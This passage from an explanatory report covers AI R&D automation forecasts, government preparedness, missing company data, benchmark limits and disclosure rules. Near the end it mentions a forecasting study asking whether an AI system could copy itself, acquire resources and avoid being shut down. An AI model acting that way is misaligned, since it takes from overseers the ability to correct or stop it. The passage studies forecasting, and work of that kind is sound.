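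| Restrict AI development heavily at once | 20 | 60 |

Building capacity is better than doing nothing whichever date is right, so a government can choose it without deciding which forecast to believe. It is also better than heavy restrictions unless the chance of the early date is above about 71 per cent. That threshold would be lower for a government that thought restrictions would do much less harm in the six-year case, and the disagreement would then be about that harm rather than about forecasts.

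Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in technical experts, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in capability and forums for international coordination, because governments will need these whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Other policies depend on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements are based on expecting an early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs is based on expecting a late one.

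Slow projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. On those figures, a new book has roughly a four-in-five chance of being in time. He recommends that governments and academics put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone justifies, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction, planning as if AI will arrive early rather than guarding against the possibility. A group can also divide the work, with some members preparing for transformative AI next year and others founding research fields.

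Waiting for evidence is worthwhile if the evidence could change the decision and the options will still be good when it arrives. Suppose preparation costs the government 40 units and would prevent a loss of 100 if the milestone is reached. The government could prepare today or wait to see whether the sign described earlier appears by next summer. There is a 40 per cent chance that it will, in which case the government pays the 40 units then. If the sign doesn't appear, the chance of the milestone falls to about 24 per cent, and the government can choose not to prepare and accept an expected loss of 24 units. The expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 24, or about 30 units, which is 10 less than the cost of preparing today.

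If preparation cost only 10 units, the government would have no reason to wait, because it would want to prepare whether or not the sign appeared. Delay can also make preparation less effective. If starting next summer would prevent only half of the loss, preparation would not be worth 40 units even after the sign appeared, so waiting would save nothing. The milestone might also arrive before the sign.

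Ord thinks waiting for the uncertainty to disappear is hopeless, because it probably won't disappear until the events are already under way. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is most comfortable to a mayor who is told the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Governments can often prepare now and commit later. For dangerous capabilities, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to assume the earlier of the plausible dates, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building testing capacity too soon. Help for workers can wait until wages or employment visibly change, but governments need to set up the programs before then, since extra unemployment insurance and retraining places take years of legislation and administration. A government could pass the law and build the payment system now, and start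 the payments only if people begin to lose their jobs.

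## Can measurement narrow the disagreement?

AI companies already have many of the numbers that people argue about in their accounts, staff records and computer logs, but outsiders see few of them. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of a leading company's research budget spent on running AI agents, which helps determine whether an acceleration can sustain itself.

They list the numbers missing from their model and ask companies to publish them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that partly overlap with that list and also track whether people can still supervise the research.

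### The missing numbers

Spending data can be used to estimate how much each input contributes to research if we assume that companies spend efficiently, so that an extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort whichever input it buys. On that assumption, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. For example, if AI labour takes 30 per cent of the research budget, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort by 0.3 per cent.

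Better models also make each agent more useful. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older studies that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. In their model, acceleration sustains itself once each point adds about 15 per cent to total research effort. A company would reach that threshold when AI labour took about half of its research spending at the upper estimate, or virtually all of it at the lower one. If a company reported a share of 10 per cent, that would support Naam's view that the loop is far too weak for a runaway, while a share of 50 per cent would make a runaway much more plausible.

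The figure would have to separate agents from other uses of chips. Chan and colleagues warn that spending on computing power can also rise because training runs get larger or chip prices change. They suggest comparing the computing power a company's own agents use with the amount used to serve its customers, which would help distinguish automation from ordinary growth.

Existing estimates are very rough. Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies use a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much of its research and development compute for experiments as for final training runs. The two estimates may define research differently, but OpenAI's own records could clarify this.

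Measuring growth in algorithmic efficiency would help settle another dispute, over whether ideas are getting harder to find too quickly for a runaway to occur. If research inputs had been growing tenfold a year, tenfold annual growth in efficiency would imply a return to research of about 1, and threefold growth would imply a return of about 0.5. Outsiders can't calculate efficiency growth well for recent models because many companies stopped disclosing their training compute in 2024.

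Companies could also count the technical advances AI produces, for example by measuring the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. They would need to weight each advance by its importance, since a thousand small speed-ups may matter less than one new way of training models.

### Trials inside companies

Whitfill and Wu couldn't establish from past spending whether labour can replace compute. A company could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour rather than human labour. The company could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, which would be cheaper still.

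Doubling labour may be too small a change to reveal much. If labour and chips matter equally at the start, twice the labour raises output 1.33-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, which is a tight bottleneck. It raises output 1.41-fold at an elasticity of 1, and 1.47-fold at Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58. Few managers could estimate output precisely enough to tell these cases apart. With ten times the labour, the gains differ much more. A company can't hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but it could give one team ten times as many agents for a month. It would then have to allow for agents that duplicate each other's work.

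A trial could also estimate how much each gain in capability adds to research, which Cunningham and colleagues consider the hardest part of the loop to measure. The company would randomly give some researchers its newest model and others an older one. Suppose it wanted to tell whether each ECI point adds 9 per cent to research effort, which is the Cunningham team's rough estimate for recent models, or 15 per cent. If researchers' output typically varies by about 50 per cent, comparing models one point apart would take around 500 researchers in each group. Comparing models five points apart would take about 20 in each group, because the gap between the two predicted effects would be five times as large. But researchers may refuse to use the older model, as many developers refused to work without AI in METR's second trial.

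The table lists seven measures. Its predictions are inferences from each side's arguments, because few forecasters have said what results they expect.

| Measure | Who could supply it | What the fast view predicts | What the slow view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour's share of research spending | AI companies | Keeps rising until it is the largest share | Levels off as chips and human judgement limit research |
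| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | AI companies, or outsiders if companies publish training compute | Keeps speeding up, even when staff and chips grow slowly | Returns to its old rate after a spurt |
| Share of advances made by AI | Research managers, checked by outside assessors | Spreads from engineering to new research directions | Stays high only where a computer can check the result |
| Output with ten times the labour and the same chips | AI companies, through trials | At least triples | Less than doubles |
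| How human researchers spend their time | AI companies, through time-tracking software | People have less and less essential work | People keep finding new essential work that AI can't do |
| How many examples AI needs to learn an unfamiliar job | Independent evaluators | Falls quickly as AI research speeds up | Stays high outside mathematics and coding |
| Output of businesses, matched to their use of AI | Statistical agencies and businesses | Rises soon after models improve | Rises years later, after businesses reorganise |

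### Benchmarks run out

Outsiders have relied heavily on benchmarks because they can run them without a company's records. Benchmarks can also give early warning, since a model has to be able to do a task before anyone can safely delegate it. But models now solve most of the tasks that are cheap to build.

Cotra explains that METR's older set had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for these instead of timing them. METR has since added longer tasks, but doing so keeps getting more expensive. If it wanted 50 new tasks that take a skilled person 32 hours, and had two people attempt each, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work. That would cost almost $1 million at $300 an hour, before METR paid anyone to design the tasks. At the pace that Kinniment and colleagues report, the time horizon would grow from 27 to 32 hours in about a month, so models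 might solve half of the new tasks before people had finished them.

The skills that matter most to the forecasts are also the hardest to test. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They rank AI research tasks from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy at the top, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. TasteVal has since tested the choice of experiments. A realistic test of strategy would need something like a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which companies keep private. Public material might already be in the model's training data.

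Evidence about the largest speed-ups may therefore arrive only shortly before full automation. A measure of the share of research that AI does could also mislead people near that point, because a rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small on a chart but raises the maximum speed-up from 20x to 100x. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing their metrics.

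### Scales without equal steps

Even unlimited new benchmarks would not settle how much better one model is than another. Lewis compares the problem to a maths test. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50 per cent better.

Capability probably isn't proportional to time horizon, even though METR reports horizons in hours, which look more like a real unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case steady growth in ability would appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

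The gaps between models' ECI scores depend on the curve Epoch AI chose to convert test scores into capability. On that curve, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark counts as one unit and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent as two. Other curves could fit the scores just as well and give different gaps. Lewis thinks this has little effect on the trend and worries more about how the mix of benchmarks has changed. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. More of the newer benchmarks also test reasoning. Either change could make steady progress look like acceleration.

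METR's older set of tasks may have had the same flaw, since it joined very short tasks to longer ones near the point where progress seemed to speed up. If so, the fact that the ECI and the time horizon both show an acceleration in 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis calls the case for this flaw far from conclusive. Reasoning models also arrived in 2024, so a real acceleration would have looked much the same.

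Some measures avoid the problem. Researchers can estimate algorithmic efficiency by measuring how much computation it takes to reach the same score as before, without knowing how far apart two scores are. But reaching an old score with less computation doesn't prove that the best models have improved.

The strength of the feedback loop is also the same on any scale. If Epoch AI made each ECI point half as large, each point would add half as much to research effort, but a given gain in efficiency would bring twice as many points. Dollars, working hours and chips are measured in equal steps too, so companies' own records of them are especially valuable.

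### What outsiders can learn

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep these records private. Chan and colleagues rate a breakdown of compute use as highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how large a company's resources are and how well it uses them. They suggest that companies report such figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide averages. But an average could hide a jump at a single company, which is the event that matters most. If AI labour's share of research spending rose from 20 to 60 per cent at one company and stayed at 20 per cent at four others of the same size, the average would rise only to 28 per cent.

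Companies may publish selectively. Toner and colleagues note that a company may share what supports the story it tells investors, while Chan and colleagues point out that a company could understate automation for fear of government intervention. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

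Outside assessors who work inside a company can check some of these claims. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and study unpublished evidence. The companies decided which of this evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the report. Anthropic had similar control over what METR could disclose in its November assessment.

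Under such terms, the public can learn what independent experts concluded and how sure they are, but often cannot check their reasons. Assessors could add more by measuring several companies in the same way, which would also help test whether agents caused the acceleration at Anthropic. For now, they can do this only if the companies cooperate.

Toner and colleagues conclude that the early transparency rules do little to reveal how far companies have automated AI research. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, but a company can do this without publishing how fast its research is moving. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which could help estimate algorithmic efficiency, but it may not cover models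 that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

Stricter rules could also make companies less open with officials. Some participants in the CSET workshop who had worked in government said AI companies were willing to share information informally. If disclosure became a legal duty, company lawyers might gain more say over what staff could tell officials. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, because an employee may see a dangerous acceleration that breaks no law, and most existing protections cover only illegal conduct.

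### Whether better data would change minds

Participants in the CSET workshop discussed whether evidence could show in advance if the fast or the slow view is right. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped write the workshop's report, and Sayash Kapoor took part in the discussions. In it, Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be enough to settle the question, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

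Each side can treat contrary evidence as temporary. In 2025, AI models were surprisingly bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. When AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect fast progress think the remaining tasks will follow, while those who expect slow progress think AI has taken the ones that are easiest to specify and check.

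The workshop considered four ways automation might proceed. In the first, each improvement helps produce a larger one. In the second, AI does more and more of the research, but the gains are too small for progress to keep accelerating. In the third, some tasks stay beyond AI and hold back the rest. In the fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that progress depends on. In all four, AI does a growing share of today's research tasks at first, so early data on automation would look much the same.

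The participants still thought the data was well worth collecting. Toner and colleagues say three indicators are especially valuable and can be collected now: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and researchers' impressions.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether shared questions could bring two sides together. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group gave AI a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers), and the sceptics gave it 0.12 per cent.

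The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the two groups. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

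That result is discouraging, but short-term evidence was less useful for that question than it is for most. Whatever forecasters learn by 2030, almost anything could happen in the seventy years that follow. Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research depend much more directly on what is happening inside AI companies now.

Such evidence can change forecasts substantially. Within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had moved their forecast dates years earlier in response. But readers of the report still disagreed about what had caused the acceleration and what would come next.

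Evidence can also widen the disagreement when it changes only one side's forecast. If a forecaster who expected fast progress moves from 2030 to 2027 and a sceptic stays at 2035, they are eight years apart instead of five. Kapoor's reaction to METR's later tests shows how a result can leave a sceptic's view unchanged. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

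Forecasters could make new data more decisive by publishing their predictions before it arrives. Suppose a company announces a trial that gives some teams ten times the labour and the same number of chips. If one forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that output will at least triple and another gives 10 per cent, either result will be a reason to trust one of them more. If both say 50 per cent, their disagreement must be about something else.
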